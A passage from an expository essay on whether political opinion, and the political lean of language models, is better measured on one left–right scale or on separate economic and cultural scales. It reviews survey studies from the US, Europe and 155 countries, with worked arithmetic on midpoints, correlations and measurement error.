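The study's findings on personal traits matter most for psychology. As the previous section described, people with a high need for closure tended to be culturally conservative but economically liberal. Low need for cognition, or low enjoyment of effortful thinking, did not go with economic conservatism, which also fits poorly with the theory of a common right-wing psychology. In studies published the same year, Cizmar and colleagues (on authoritarianism), Hibbing and colleagues (on sensitivity to threat) and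 Carl (on cognitive ability) also reported results that fit cultural conservatism better than economic conservatism.

On a single scale, opposite effects like these can cancel out. Suppose people with a high need for closure score 0.3 points further right than others on cultural questions and 0.3 points further left on economic ones. In a questionnaire with five questions of each kind, the average difference is 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0, a false null that a larger sample won't correct.

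The result also depends on the mix of questions, so two careful researchers could publish opposite findings about the same population. With eight cultural questions and two economic ones, the same people differ by 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.18, and the trait seems to be associated with conservatism. If those proportions are reversed, the difference is −0.18, and the trait seems to be associated with liberalism.

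A trait that matters for only one scale produces a subtler error. If it moves people 0.4 points to the right on culture and not at all on economics, a balanced questionnaire shows an average shift of 0.2 points. A reader would take this to mean that people with the trait are mildly more conservative on both scales, which describes neither set of opinions.

Asking people for their own left–right position has the same problem, because someone can identify as conservative for cultural reasons while holding left-wing economic views. Malka and Soto (2015) report consistent evidence that people with strong needs for security and certainty identify with the political right and hold traditional cultural attitudes. A study that measured only identification would seem to confirm that such people want right-wing policies in general, whatever their economic views.

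Separate scales do not fix every misleading average. In *Open versus Closed*, Johnston, Lavine and Federico argue that the link between personality and economic opinions depends on how closely people follow politics. Among people who dislike uncertainty, those who pay little attention to politics tend to want economic protection, such as a stronger safety net. Those who follow politics closely tend to take their economic opinions from the party that shares their cultural outlook, which moves them to the right. If disliking uncertainty moved the inattentive half of the population 0.2 points left on economics and the attentive half 0.2 points right, even a purely economic scale would show no average effect. Researchers would also have to analyze the two groups separately.

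These findings are all associations in surveys, so they don't establish that personality causes political opinions. But the choice between one scale and two hardly depends on causation, because a combined score will misdescribe the relationship whenever a trait is related to the two scales in opposite directions.

### Where each study puts the middle

If a third of Americans hold mixed positions, other surveys should find them too. The best-known comparison is the Voter Study Group's *Political Divisions in 2016 and Beyond* (2017), in which the political scientist Lee Drutman used VOTER Survey data to map the 2016 electorate. He too used an economic and a cultural scale but had no category for moderates, so the table below also gives the ANES shares with moderates left out.

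| Group | ANES, 2012 | ANES, 2012, without moderates | VOTER Survey, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 19% | 24% | 44.6% |
| Conservatives | 27% | 34% | 22.7% |
| Libertarians | 22% | 28% | 3.8% |
| Populists | 11% | 14% | 28.9% |
| Moderates | 21% | – | – |

One study finds twice as many libertarians as populists, while the other finds more than seven populists for every libertarian. Four years of political change can't plausibly explain the difference.

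Most of the gap comes from where each study puts the midpoint. Carmines and colleagues set zero at the average respondent, so "economically left" means further left than the average American. Drutman coded each answer from −1 for the traditional left-wing position to +1 for the traditional right-wing one and averaged them without recentering, so "economically left" means giving more left-wing answers than right-wing ones. Suppose the average American scores −0.3 on Drutman's economic scale. Someone at −0.2 is economically left for Drutman but economically right for Carmines and colleagues. If she is also culturally conservative, Drutman would classify her as a populist, while Carmines and colleagues would classify her as a conservative.

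A little arithmetic shows how much depends on this. Liberals and populists together are everyone on the economic left. Liberals and libertarians together are everyone on the cultural left. Subtracting the second sum from the first removes the liberals and leaves

populists − libertarians = economic left − cultural left.

In the VOTER Survey, 73.5 percent of people were on the economic left and 48.4 percent were on the cultural left. That 25.1-point difference equals the gap between populists (28.9 percent), who are left on economics and right on culture, and libertarians (3.8 percent), who are the reverse. If Drutman had cut both scales at the median, each side would have had 50 percent and the two mixed groups would have been the same size. Whether America has more populists or libertarians therefore depends on where the middle of each scale is set.

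The choice of questions widened the gap. Drutman's economic scale included questions about the importance of Social Security and Medicare and about free trade. Both Clinton and Trump voters valued the two programmes and were sceptical of trade, so these questions pushed nearly everyone to the left. The cultural scale covered attitudes towards abortion, same-sex marriage, transgender people's use of bathrooms, immigrants, Muslims and African Americans. Carmines and colleagues treat race mainly as part of the economic dimension. A white voter who wants higher taxes on the rich and resents programmes for black Americans therefore moves towards the populist corner on Drutman's map, but on theirs that resentment can offset some of the voter's economic leftism.

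The two sets of "populists" even voted differently in the same election. In the ANES, 27 percent of populists who voted in 2012 chose Romney. Drutman's populists were 29 percent of the electorate, with almost 16 points having voted for Romney and about 8 for Barack Obama, so they favored Romney by about two to one. Many of them were evidently Republicans with conservative cultural views and only mildly left-wing answers on economics. Trump won this group by about three to one in 2016, but much of that margin came from people who already voted Republican. Among the populists who had voted for Obama, 27 percent switched to Trump and 59 percent voted for Hillary Clinton. The switchers were roughly 2 percent of the electorate, enough to matter in a close election but far fewer than the 29 percent classed as populists.

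Drutman deliberately kept the absolute midpoint because moving zero to the median would hide that Americans can be left of centre on one set of issues and right of centre on another. This makes sense if the aim is to find which policies might win a majority, but the midpoint depends on how the questions are worded, and adding a few more about popular programmes would classify still more people as economic leftists. A midpoint at the average avoids this, but it moves with the public, so if everyone shifted equally to the left, the groups would stay the same size. Scoring language models raises the same difficulty, including for a two-score measure that cites Carmines and colleagues. A model whose answers favour slightly higher taxes can be left of the neutral answer and right of the average voter.

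The studies agree much better on the total share of mixed voters. The two mixed groups add up to 33 percent in the ANES and 32.7 percent in the VOTER Survey. The match is partly luck, because the ANES figure leaves out moderates who lean different ways on the two scales. Mixed voters are still a sizable group in both studies, but neither study gives a reliable separate count of populists or libertarians.

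### The choice of issues in Europe

Rovny and Marks came to a two-scale view by studying public opinion in the European Union. A pollster can draw a random sample of voters, but nobody has a complete list of political issues to sample from. Any issue also divides into narrower ones. Abortion, for instance, includes abortion after the first trimester and abortion after rape. Researchers therefore have to choose their issues, and the choice affects how many dimensions they find, which helps explain why surveys disagree.

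Rovny and Marks applied the same technique to three large surveys in the same twelve countries, counting every dimension that captured more variation than a single question. The European Election Study produced three to five dimensions, the European Social Survey five to seven, and the International Social Survey Programme eight to ten. The number depended more on the survey than on the country. Rovny and Marks suspect this is because the surveys differ in how many questions they ask and how detailed the questions are. Someone's general ideology is a good guide to whether they want the government to intervene in the economy, but a poorer guide to whether they want more spending on a particular programme.

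The data alone don't settle how many scales to use, so Rovny and Marks sorted their statements into two scales in advance, much as Carmines and colleagues did. They accept that one scale may be enough within a single country, but they think comparisons between countries need two, because the relationship between the scales reverses between parts of Europe. This reversal also counts against the idea that a common psychology links the two scales, since such a link should run in the same direction everywhere.

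The reversal affects what people mean when they call themselves left-wing. Rovny and Marks tested which of twelve statements predicted respondents' own left–right placement in France and the Czech Republic. Opinions on redistribution, state ownership and private enterprise predicted it in both countries. In France, opposition to immigration and to same-sex marriage also predicted a placement further right, but in the Czech Republic neither had any detectable relationship with self-placement. Pollsters can therefore infer something about a Czech voter's economic views from her calling herself left-wing, but almost nothing about her views on immigration.

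## The case that two scales are too few

Rovny and Marks found anywhere from three to ten dimensions in European survey data before settling on two, and a study covering 155 countries arrived at five, so using two is partly a matter of choice. Some critics of using two think the economic and cultural scales mean different things to different people, or leave out important conflicts. Others doubt that most people's opinions line up along any scale.

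### What voters mean by "economic" and "cultural"

Most surveys give people a list of statements, and the researcher decides which axis each statement belongs to. Gidron and Tichelbaecker (2025), in *The European Ideological Space in Voters' Own Words*, asked people in the United States and nine European countries to describe the economic and cultural disputes that shape their country's politics, then looked at which issues came up.

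Gidron and Tichelbaecker conclude that there are several two-dimensional spaces, and that people don't separate the two axes. About 40 percent of respondents in Germany and Italy mentioned immigration when asked about cultural disputes, but only 11 percent did in Poland. Close to 30 percent of Germans named the environment as an economic dispute, while almost nobody in Greece did. Within countries, older people were more likely to think of immigration as the cultural conflict, while younger people were more likely to think of LGBT rights and sexism. Across the whole sample, the environment came up more often as an economic issue than as a cultural one, although GAL–TAN has "green" in its name. Right-wing respondents who brought up inequality often complained about both redistribution and culture, saying that the government gives economic favours to immigrants or LGBT people whom they consider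 undeserving.

The survey has limits as evidence against two scales. Its questions named the economic and cultural disputes, so the answers can't show whether people would have divided politics that way unprompted. People can also have a position on an issue without mentioning it, and a Pole who doesn't think of immigration as a cultural dispute may still want less of it. Researchers can compare people's responses to the same statements whatever those people think "cultural" means, and Gidron and Tichelbaecker themselves call the distinction between economic and cultural disputes analytically useful.

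A fixed list of statements doesn't help when someone is left on some cultural issues and right on others, though. Someone who is strongly against immigration and strongly for gay rights looks like a moderate on the cultural scale, just as a populist does on a single left–right scale.

### Conflict over the establishment

Some political conflicts are hardly about policy. *American Politics in Two Dimensions* (Uscinski, Enders and colleagues, 2021) argues that many Americans see politics less as left against right than as the people against a corrupt establishment. Its anti-establishment dimension combines conspiracy thinking, hostility to elites and Manicheanism, the view that politics is a struggle between good and evil.

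Uscinski and colleagues surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2019. Respondents said how far they agreed with eight statements, such as "Official government accounts of events cannot be trusted". They also gave their party, their ideological label and their feelings towards each party. A factor analysis put the eight statements on one factor and the left–right measures on another. When the two factors were allowed to correlate, the correlation was only 0.066. A survey of 2,023 adults in March 2020 showed the same factor structure.

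The anti-establishment score also predicted things that the left–right score didn't. Its correlation with support for political violence was 0.26, against −0.03 for left–right position, though 0.26 is modest and means only about 7 percent of shared variation. People with high scores felt warmer towards both Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders, but not towards Joe Biden. An analyst with only a left–right scale would put Trump's and Sanders's supporters far apart and miss the anti-establishment views that some of them share.

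The two dimensions in the article's title are a left–right factor and hostility to the establishment, not the economic and cultural scales. The left–right factor contains no policy questions, so the study shows that hostility to the establishment is separate from partisanship, but not that it is separate from both economic and cultural opinion. Uscinski and colleagues say in a footnote that they aren't claiming public opinion has exactly two dimensions. The wording of the questions may also have helped produce the result. Agreement counts as anti-establishment on all eight statements, so people who agree with nearly anything score high, while the left–right questions used other formats.

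A defender of two scales can accept most of this. The economic and cultural scales measure what people want the government to do, while the anti-establishment scale measures how far they trust whoever runs it. Two scales can place people correctly on taxes and abortion without measuring trust, but a study of support for outsider candidates should probably include it.

### Opinions without an ideology

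A more radical objection is that most people have no ideology to measure. Converse concluded this in 1964, and Kalmoe's *Uses & Abuses of Ideology in Political Psychology* (conference paper 2018, journal article 2020) defends that conclusion with several decades of American surveys. Kalmoe divided respondents by political knowledge and checked whether their opinions were coherent, stable and related to their other political choices. Only the most knowledgeable 20 to 30 percent met these criteria.

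Adding a second scale doesn't help describe people who lack a coherent ideology. Kalmoe tested belief in equality and belief in traditional morality separately, which is close to using an economic and a cultural scale, and neither did better than general ideology. This is because people need to follow politics to learn which opinions go together, and many don't. In a 2012 Pew survey, only 53 percent of Americans identified the Republicans as the party of smaller government, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Kalmoe's paper predates the 2020 survey in which Abramowitz found much tighter connections between issues, so the share of people with a coherent ideology may have grown since.

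Broockman (2015) argues in *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation* that people do have real opinions, but hold them issue by issue. The study offered seven concrete policies on each of twelve issues, with the typical Democratic position at 3, a moderate one at 4, the typical Republican one at 5, and more extreme policies on either side. When 515 people answered again two months later, their answers on the same issue correlated at 0.56 on average, while answers on different issues correlated at only 0.13.

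Some defenders of scales blame low correlations between issues on careless answers, which could hide an underlying ideology. Carelessness would also lower the correlation between two answers on the same issue, so that correlation can be used as a measure of reliability. When two issues are measured equally reliably, the standard correction divides the correlation between them (typically 0.13) by their reliability (0.56), which gives about 0.23. So even if every changed answer was a mistake, a typical pair of issues would have only about 5 percent of their variation in common.

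Broockman thinks this is a problem with any number of dimensions, because a score on any of them mostly measures consistency across issues. Health care and unions are both economic issues, but someone who picks policy 1 on the first and policy 7 on the second averages 4, the moderate option, on an economic scale. On the typical issue, about 45 percent of people in the survey chose a policy more extreme than either party's, and those with middling ideology scores were no less likely to do so than anyone else.

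Scores of this kind can also make a faithful representative look like an extremist. Suppose five voters each take the liberal side on three issues out of five, in combinations that give every issue a liberal majority of three to two. A legislator who follows the majority on every issue votes liberal all five times, and so gets a more liberal score than any of the voters.

In *Moderates*, Fowler, Hill and colleagues (2023) reply that mixed answers often come from people who really are in the middle. A centrist might oppose raising the minimum wage to $20 and also oppose cutting it to $5, which counts as one conservative answer and one liberal one. Their statistical model sorts people into three types: those whose answers fit a single left–right line, those with genuine opinions that don't fit it, and those who answer as if at random. Most Americans fell into the first group.

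Broockman and Lauderdale (2025) argue in *"Moderates"* that the model was bound to favour that group. It lets ideological voters fall anywhere along a line, but requires all voters with genuine non-ideological opinions to share one pattern of answers, which amounts to a single point. More people will be close to a line than to a point, whatever they believe. They simulated voters with opinions in two separate domains, which could be economic and social issues. The model labelled people in one mixed quadrant non-ideological, but treated those in the opposite quadrant as moderates on the single line. With real voters, that could mean calling populists idiosyncratic and libertarians centrist. This criticism weakens the case for one scale more than the case for two, since two scales would have described all the simulated voters well, but it doesn't settle how many real voters need more than two.

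In the draft working paper *A Political Spectrograph*, Sabin-Miller, McGrath and Eisenberg (2026) offer a way to reconcile some of these findings. They asked 508 Americans to place themselves between −50 (most liberal) and +50 (most conservative), first overall and then on thirteen issues. The overall placement correlated at 0.88 with the average of the thirteen. Yet people near the middle varied more from issue to issue than people near the ends did, and by more than the limits of the scale could explain, so many moderates were mixing liberal and conservative opinions. Respondents of all parties also broadly agreed on how liberal or conservative various political statements were. Sabin-Miller and colleagues suggest that people use the left–right line as a shared language for reporting their opinions, even if they don't use it to form them. If so, a scale can summarize someone's opinions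 well on average without reliably showing what they think about a particular issue. The study didn't test a two-dimensional scale.

### What another dimension costs

The usual answer to all these objections is that a map can be useful without being complete, and that more detail creates problems of its own. Sabin-Miller and colleagues point out that extra axes require more data, that some statements are irrelevant to some of the axes, and that the results are harder to display. Fowler and colleagues needed at least 20 questions per person for reliable estimates, even with one ideological line.

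To calculate the loss of reliability in a simple case, suppose a questionnaire has 64 statements and the answers vary around a model's true position with a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of an average is then 1 divided by the square root of the number of statements in it. The figures below show this error when the researcher divides the statements equally among the scales.

| Scores reported | Statements per score | Standard error |
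|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 32 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.35 |

A half-point gap between two models would be nearly three times its standard error on the single score, so it would be hard to attribute to chance. On any one of the eight scores, the same gap would be no larger than its standard error.

A researcher can easily reduce some of this noise by asking a language model about the same statement a thousand times, which removes most of the random variation in its replies. Repetition doesn't make up for having only eight statements about migration, because a different eight might have produced a different score. More scores are also harder to understand. Two scales give four quadrants, most of which have familiar names, while eight scales give 256 combinations of left and right.

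### A score for every issue

Researchers have already scored language models by policy area. Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, collected 239 statements from voting-advice questionnaires in seven European countries and sorted most of them into eight areas. They tested models that are now old, including GPT-3.5 and three sizes of Llama 2. To exclude accidental answers, they put each statement to a model in several wordings, including negated and reversed ones, and sampled 30 responses to each prompt. They counted a statement only if the model's position stayed consistent across the wordings and samples.

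Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) updated the work in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, using the same statements on the open models OLMo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia. They code each statement as +1 if agreeing with it supports a policy and −1 if agreeing opposes it. They then multiply the code by the model's response, which runs from −1 (disagree) to 1 (agree), and average the products. For example, if three statements on restricting migration have codes of +1, +1 and −1, and the model's responses are 0.4, −0.2 and 0.8, the products are 0.4, −0.2 and −0.8. The score is their average, −0.2, which is a weak stance against restriction.

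The two studies give rather different profiles:

| Policy | Medium and large models, 2024 study | Most models, 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Expanded welfare state | For | For |
| Liberal economic policy | Moderately for | Against |
| Restrictive financial policy | Moderately for | Against |
| Liberal society | For | For |
| Law and order | Mostly for | Very weak stance |
| Restrictive migration policy | No clear stance | Against |
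| Environmental protection | For | For |
| Open foreign policy | Mostly no clear stance | For |

Separate economic and cultural scores would have hidden much of the 2024 result. On economics, the models supported both a bigger welfare state and, more moderately, freer markets and tighter public finances. On culture, most of them combined support for a liberal society with support for law and order. Ceron and colleagues concluded that the models had political biases but no consistent worldview. The law-and-order finding is the most surprising, but it needs some caution because the three annotators agreed least about which statements belonged in that area. Their agreement was 0.58, compared with 0.88 for migration, on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using many scores also leaves fewer answers for each. The two smallest models, each with 7 billion parameters, gave fewer than six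 reliable answers in most areas.

Almost all the scores in the 2025 study lean left, so merging the areas into two scores would lose much less. That doesn't prove that models have become more consistent, because the two studies tested different models, and Pythia, the oldest model in the 2025 study, slightly favoured restricting migration. A sensible auditor would calculate a score for each area first and merge the scores only where they agree.

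Scores by area can also help to explain a model's lean. Ceron and colleagues compared the models' stances with those in samples of their training documents, and the correlation across the eight areas averaged 0.88. With only an economic and a cultural score per model, this correlation would be meaningless, because a straight line fits any two points. Eight points are also very few, and the correlation doesn't show that changing the documents would change the models' stances.

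Measuring bias on single issues creates a different difficulty. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) examined what six models wrote about 107 issues in the 2026 Swedish election. When the prompt was neutral, most of GPT's responses were neutral or ambivalent on 77 issues. Most of Grok's responses supported the proposal on 50 issues, and no model mostly opposed a proposal on any issue. Because some proposals were left-wing and others right-wing, these figures alone can't show whether Grok leans left or right. Finding that out requires assigning each issue to a side, which brings back the choice of scales.

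Some issues have no obvious left or right side. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, tested nine models on 24 sensitive issues, including the blockade of Qatar. In disputes between countries with different languages, the models tended to favour the side whose language the prompt was in. That tendency fits on neither the economic nor the cultural scale.

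Models can also have a general habit that looks like a political position. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, asked models how they would vote in Swiss referenda. Two of them voted no on 83 to 94 percent of the proposals, rejecting progressive and conservative ones at similar rates. Barmettler interprets this as aversion to change. A researcher who scored each no as a vote for the opposite side could mistake such a model for a moderate.

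## Do economic and cultural opinions go together?

Economic and cultural opinions increasingly go together in the United States, and most of the evidence for a single scale is American. Two large studies tested whether this holds across most of the world. They used mostly different surveys and different methods, and both found that in a typical country, knowing someone's economic opinions barely helps predict their cultural ones.

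### Ninety-nine nations

*Are Cultural and Economic Conservatism Positively Correlated?* (Malka, Lelkes and Soto, 2017) used data from the World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey. It included every national sample with at least one usable economic question and one usable cultural question. These 229 samples came from 99 nations and covered 325,802 respondents surveyed between 1989 and 2014.

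They had three cultural measures:

- **Sexual morality:** the average of two ratings, from 1 (never) to 10 (always), of whether abortion and homosexuality can be justified
- **Immigration:** a choice of four policies, from letting in anyone who wants to work to letting in nobody
- **Women's role:** whether men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce

The two economic measures were:

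- **Social welfare:** the average of two ten-point questions, on whether incomes should be more equal and whether the government should make sure everyone is provided for
- **Business ownership:** a ten-point question on whether private or government ownership should increase

Malka and colleagues did not combine the answers into one cultural and one economic scale, because they were too loosely related. Even the two ratings that make up the sexual morality measure correlated at only 0.41 on average, and the two welfare questions at 0.22. Opinions on business ownership had no consistent relationship with opinions on welfare, although both are economic issues.

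Malka and colleagues paired each of three cultural measures with each of two economic measures, making six pairs. They calculated the correlation within each pair for each nation, scoring every answer so that a positive correlation means right-wing cultural opinions go with right-wing economic ones.

| Cultural measure | Economic measure | Average correlation | Nations significantly positive | Nations significantly negative |
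|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual morality | Social welfare | −0.03 | 15.3% | 37.8% |
| Sexual morality | Business ownership | −0.02 | 20.8% | 35.4% |
| Immigration | Social welfare | −0.05 | 11.1% | 46.9% |
| Immigration | Business ownership | −0.06 | 7.4% | 58.0% |
| Women's role | Social welfare | −0.01 | 12.2% | 36.7% |
| Women's role | Business ownership | −0.02 | 8.2% | 34.0% |

In every row of the table, more nations have a significantly negative correlation than a significantly positive one. A significant correlation is one that chance would rarely produce, but it can still be very small. With about 3,300 respondents in the average nation, a correlation of 0.035 in either direction is significant. The average correlations in the table all correspond to less than half a percent of shared variation. So the study is strong evidence against the usual left–right pairing of economic and cultural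 opinions, and much weaker evidence for the opposite pairing.

Controlling for sex, age, education and income weakened the negative relationships further. People with right-wing views on any of the three cultural measures were still slightly to the left on business ownership. On social welfare, only opposition to immigration still predicted more left-wing views.

### Protection and freedom

Malka and colleagues interpret the negative correlations as a contrast between protection and freedom. People at one end want the government to protect both their income and their traditional way of life, while those at the other want fewer restrictions on both markets and private behaviour. On the four-quadrant map, this contrast runs along the diagonal from populists to libertarians, crossing the usual one from the consistent left to the consistent right.

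Feldman and Johnston had found a similar combination among Americans with a high need for closure. Malka and colleagues looked for it in the two survey rounds that asked about needs for security and certainty, from 2005–07 and 2010–14. People with stronger needs for security were further right on every cultural measure and further left on every economic one. Lower income and less education were each associated with the same combination. The measure of security needs was rough because it combined only five questions whose answers were not closely related, but that makes a consistent pattern harder to find.

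Immigration fits the protection pattern best. Of the three cultural measures, opposition to immigration was most often linked to left-wing economic views. Someone may want a generous welfare state but not want newcomers to use it. Western European parties seldom offer that combination, which is partly why Malka and colleagues think radical right parties can gain by moving left on economics.

They think the main force in the other direction is the left–right package of opinions that people pick up by following politics. Consistent with this, greater political engagement made the relationship more positive for four of the six pairs, and the effect was larger in developed countries and in countries with less traditional sexual morality. Even so, the correlations were only near zero or slightly positive among highly engaged people in highly developed countries, and they tended to be slightly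 negative among everyone else.

A communist past made a bigger difference. The table compares the 27 formerly communist nations with the rest on one pair, and the 25 of them with immigration data on another.

| Pair | Nations | Significantly positive | Significantly negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual morality and social welfare | Post-communist | 3.7% | 77.8% |
| Sexual morality and social welfare | All others | 19.7% | 22.5% |
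| Immigration and business ownership | Post-communist | 0.0% | 84.0% |
| Immigration and business ownership | All others | 10.7% | 46.4% |

For sexual morality, most of the negative tendency comes from post-communist countries. Elsewhere, nations with positive and negative associations are nearly equal in number. For immigration, negative associations are more common in both groups. Malka and colleagues suggest that state ownership and equal incomes were the established order under communism, so people attached to what is familiar had a reason to defend them along with traditional morality. This matches the party data from Central and Eastern Europe.

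None of these comparisons shows what causes the differences. For example, developed countries also differ from others in their party systems, which Malka and colleagues did not measure.

### Linking surveys from 155 countries

Five measures made from seven questions capture a person's politics only crudely. *What Societies Are Polarized About* (Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman, 2026) builds much longer scales by combining twelve international survey programmes with national election studies from 17 countries, which together contain 1,378 different questions. The analysis covers 2.13 million people in 155 countries, surveyed in 2013 or later.

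A Kenyan in one survey and a Dane in another may not have answered any of the same questions. To compare them, Ibrahim and colleagues used 152 questions that at least two survey programmes ask in equivalent form. Their statistical model gives each person a position on a line and each question a set of thresholds on that line. A person to the right of a threshold will probably choose a more conservative answer. Suppose one survey asks about abortion and homosexuality, and another asks about homosexuality and immigration. The thresholds for the homosexuality question are the same in both surveys, so the answers to it show how far apart the two groups of people are. The model can then place the thresholds for abortion and immigration on the same line.

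Ibrahim and colleagues did this separately for five dimensions:

- **Social liberalism:** homosexuality, abortion, immigrants and ethnic minorities
- **Economic left–right:** redistribution, progressive taxation, and government responsibility for welfare and health care
- **Democratic commitment:** authoritarian values, and satisfaction with how democracy is working
- **Anti-elite sentiment:** perceptions of corruption and distrust of institutions
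- **Religion in government:** support for religious authority over law and politics, as opposed to personal faith

The social dimension is the closest to the cultural scale. Ibrahim and colleagues could correlate it with the economic dimension in 96 countries, and the median correlation was 0.01. The correlation was positive in 52 percent of the countries and negative in the rest. It exceeded 0.1 in only 24 countries and 0.2 in only nine.

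The United States had the highest correlation, at +0.54, followed by Canada at +0.48 and the Netherlands at +0.37. Most of the countries above 0.1 are established democracies, but Pakistan came fourth at +0.29, and Bangladesh, Tunisia and Malaysia were all above 0.19. Seven countries were below −0.1, five of them post-communist countries in Europe. Hungary was the lowest at −0.16.

Malka and colleagues found a general tilt towards negative correlations, but Ibrahim and colleagues did not. The difference may come from the longer scales or from the years covered, since much of the earlier data dates from the 1990s. It hardly matters for choosing between one scale and two, because a typical correlation of −0.03 or 0.01 is close to zero.

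Ibrahim and colleagues also checked whether economic and social opinions are more closely related among people who follow politics. Across all 89 countries with the necessary data, they were not. But in ten countries where these opinions were clearly related, the median correlation rose from 0.12 among the least interested third of people to 0.28 among the most interested. Choosing countries for their high correlations and then reporting those correlations would be circular, so the researchers also chose the countries using a random half of the respondents and measured the correlations in the other half, where the rise was nearly as large. This supports Converse's idea that people learn which opinions belong together, but suggests that those who follow politics closely learn the left–right package only where politicians offer one.

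The other three dimensions are also hard to fit on a two-scale map. Support for religious authority in government had a median correlation of zero with social conservatism across the 29 countries where the two could be compared. In many countries, answers to questions about religion and abortion may have little to do with each other, even though an American researcher might naturally put both on the same cultural scale.

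In 72 of 154 countries, the sharpest division was over democracy, elites or religion in government. Ibrahim and colleagues defined the sharpest division as the dimension on which opinions were most spread out, after adjusting for how spread out they usually are on that dimension and in that country. This finding is less reliable than the correlations, because when two survey programmes covered the same country, their results showed the same sharpest division only 41 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance.

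### Measurement error

Careless survey answers lower correlations, so a sceptic could argue that economic and cultural opinions go together everywhere but surveys are too noisy to show it.

The correction applied to Broockman's data works here too. Ibrahim and colleagues report a reliability (the share of variation that isn't noise) of 0.70 for the social scale and 0.74 for the economic one. Because the two differ, we divide each correlation by the square root of their product, √(0.70 × 0.74) ≈ 0.72. The American correlation rises from 0.54 to 0.75 and the Hungarian one moves from −0.16 to −0.22, but the median stays at about 0.01. If the true correlation in the median country were 0.54, both scales would need a reliability of about 0.02 to produce a figure that low, meaning almost all of their variation would be noise.

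These reliabilities are for the whole dataset, and reliability is lower in some regions. When Ibrahim and colleagues re-estimated the economic scale using only African respondents, the question weights were almost unrelated to those in the full model. A correlation near zero in an African country may therefore mean that the economic questions don't measure economic opinions well there.

Scoring a question backwards is more dangerous than noise because it can cancel or even reverse a real correlation. With so many questionnaires, it is easy to miss a question that needs reversing. Ibrahim and colleagues had to reverse 237 questions, which changed their estimates more than any decision about the statistical model. In a later check, a question's direction within a survey differed from its direction in the overall model in only 1.5 percent of cases. That check would miss a survey in which every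 question on a scale was backwards. To catch such cases, the researchers had a language model answer the questions as 75 imaginary people with known political outlooks, and used the answers only to determine each question's direction.

The measures in the earlier study were noisier. For an average of two questions that correlate at *r*, the standard estimate of reliability is 2*r*/(1 + *r*), which gives about 0.59 for sexual morality and 0.36 for social welfare. Correcting for this noise roughly doubles the average correlation between them, from −0.03 to −0.06, which is still very small.

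The same correction for noise helps reconcile two American figures. In Malka and colleagues' supplementary tables, the correlation between views on sexual morality and views on social welfare was between 0.15 and 0.19 in four American surveys from 1995 to 2011. The correction raises this to roughly 0.33 to 0.41. The growing polarisation that Abramowitz documents may explain some of the remaining gap to 0.54.

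Even so, the American figure is less certain than it looks. Among Americans whose surveys also asked about political interest, Ibrahim and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.09. It was 0.01 for the least interested third and 0.31 for the most interested. The surveys probably differ in which questions they ask and how many. The high figure agrees with Abramowitz's analysis of the 2020 election study.

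Some people favour high numbers on ten-point scales whatever the question. In the World Values Survey, 10 is the left-wing answer on abortion, homosexuality and business ownership but the right-wing answer on both welfare questions. This habit would therefore make left–right positions on sexual morality correlate negatively with those on welfare and positively with those on ownership. Zambia showed this pattern in 2007, with correlations of −0.16 for welfare and +0.11 for ownership. But the habit can't explain the worldwide result, because the average correlation with ownership is also negative.

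### How much one number keeps

The correlation also determines how much information a researcher keeps when averaging two scores. Let *E* be a person's economic score and *C* their cultural score, both standardised to have an average of 0 and a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 1. The total variance is then 1 + 1 = 2.

Every pair of scores can be rewritten as a sum and a difference without losing anything. Dividing both by √2 keeps the total variance at 2, and amounts to turning the map by 45 degrees:

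- (*E* + *C*)/√2 has variance 1 + *r*
- (*E* − *C*)/√2 has variance 1 − *r*

The average of the two scores is half their sum, so it keeps (1 + *r*)/2 of the total variance. The remaining (1 − *r*)/2 comes from differences between a person's economic and cultural positions, which averaging removes.

A researcher could keep half the variance even by ignoring culture altogether. The economic score alone keeps all of its own variance and predicts *r*² of the cultural variance, which makes (1 + *r*²)/2 of the total. The table compares the two options.

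| Country | Correlation | Kept by the average | Kept by the economic score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +0.54 | 77% | 65% |
| Canada | +0.48 | 74% | 62% |
| Sweden | +0.18 | 59% | 52% |
| Median of 96 countries | +0.01 | 50.5% | 50% |
| Hungary | −0.16 | 42% | 51% |

In the median country, averaging the economic and cultural scores is practically no better than using only one of them, and in Hungary it is worse. The best single number for Hungary would be the difference between the two scores, which keeps 58 percent of their variation and places people on a scale from protection to freedom instead of from left to right.

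On these figures, one left–right scale is a fair summary of public opinion in the United States but a poor one in most countries. In the United States, it would keep about 88 percent of the variance with the correction for noise, but less than 60 percent with the uncorrected World Values Survey correlations. In 72 of the 96 countries, the correlation between economic and cultural opinions is 0.1 or lower, so a single scale keeps at most 55 percent.

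### Taking a scale abroad

An American who is one standard deviation to the right of average on cultural questions is typically about half a standard deviation to the right on economic ones. A researcher in the United States can therefore write a questionnaire with too many cultural questions and still get a reasonable idea of people's economic views. Testing it on more Americans would not reveal the problem. In Hungary, culturally conservative people tend to be a little to the left on economics, so the same questionnaire would point slightly the wrong way on economic views.

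A balanced questionnaire doesn't solve this. More Hungarians than Americans would still average out near the middle, so the researcher might conclude that Hungarians are more moderate even if both groups held equally strong opinions on each scale.

Asking people to place themselves on a left–right scale doesn't avoid the difficulty either. Ibrahim and colleagues found that social conservatism correlated at +0.51 with calling oneself right-wing in the United States, but at −0.13 in Slovakia, where people who call themselves right-wing are, if anything, slightly more socially liberal than others.

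Whether a language model's opinions count as coherent also depends on the country used for comparison. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people often call models ideologically incoherent without saying what they are comparing the models with. A model that favours higher taxes and tighter limits on immigration looks inconsistent by American standards, but many Hungarian voters would find this combination ordinary.

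## Computing an economic and a cultural score from a model's answers

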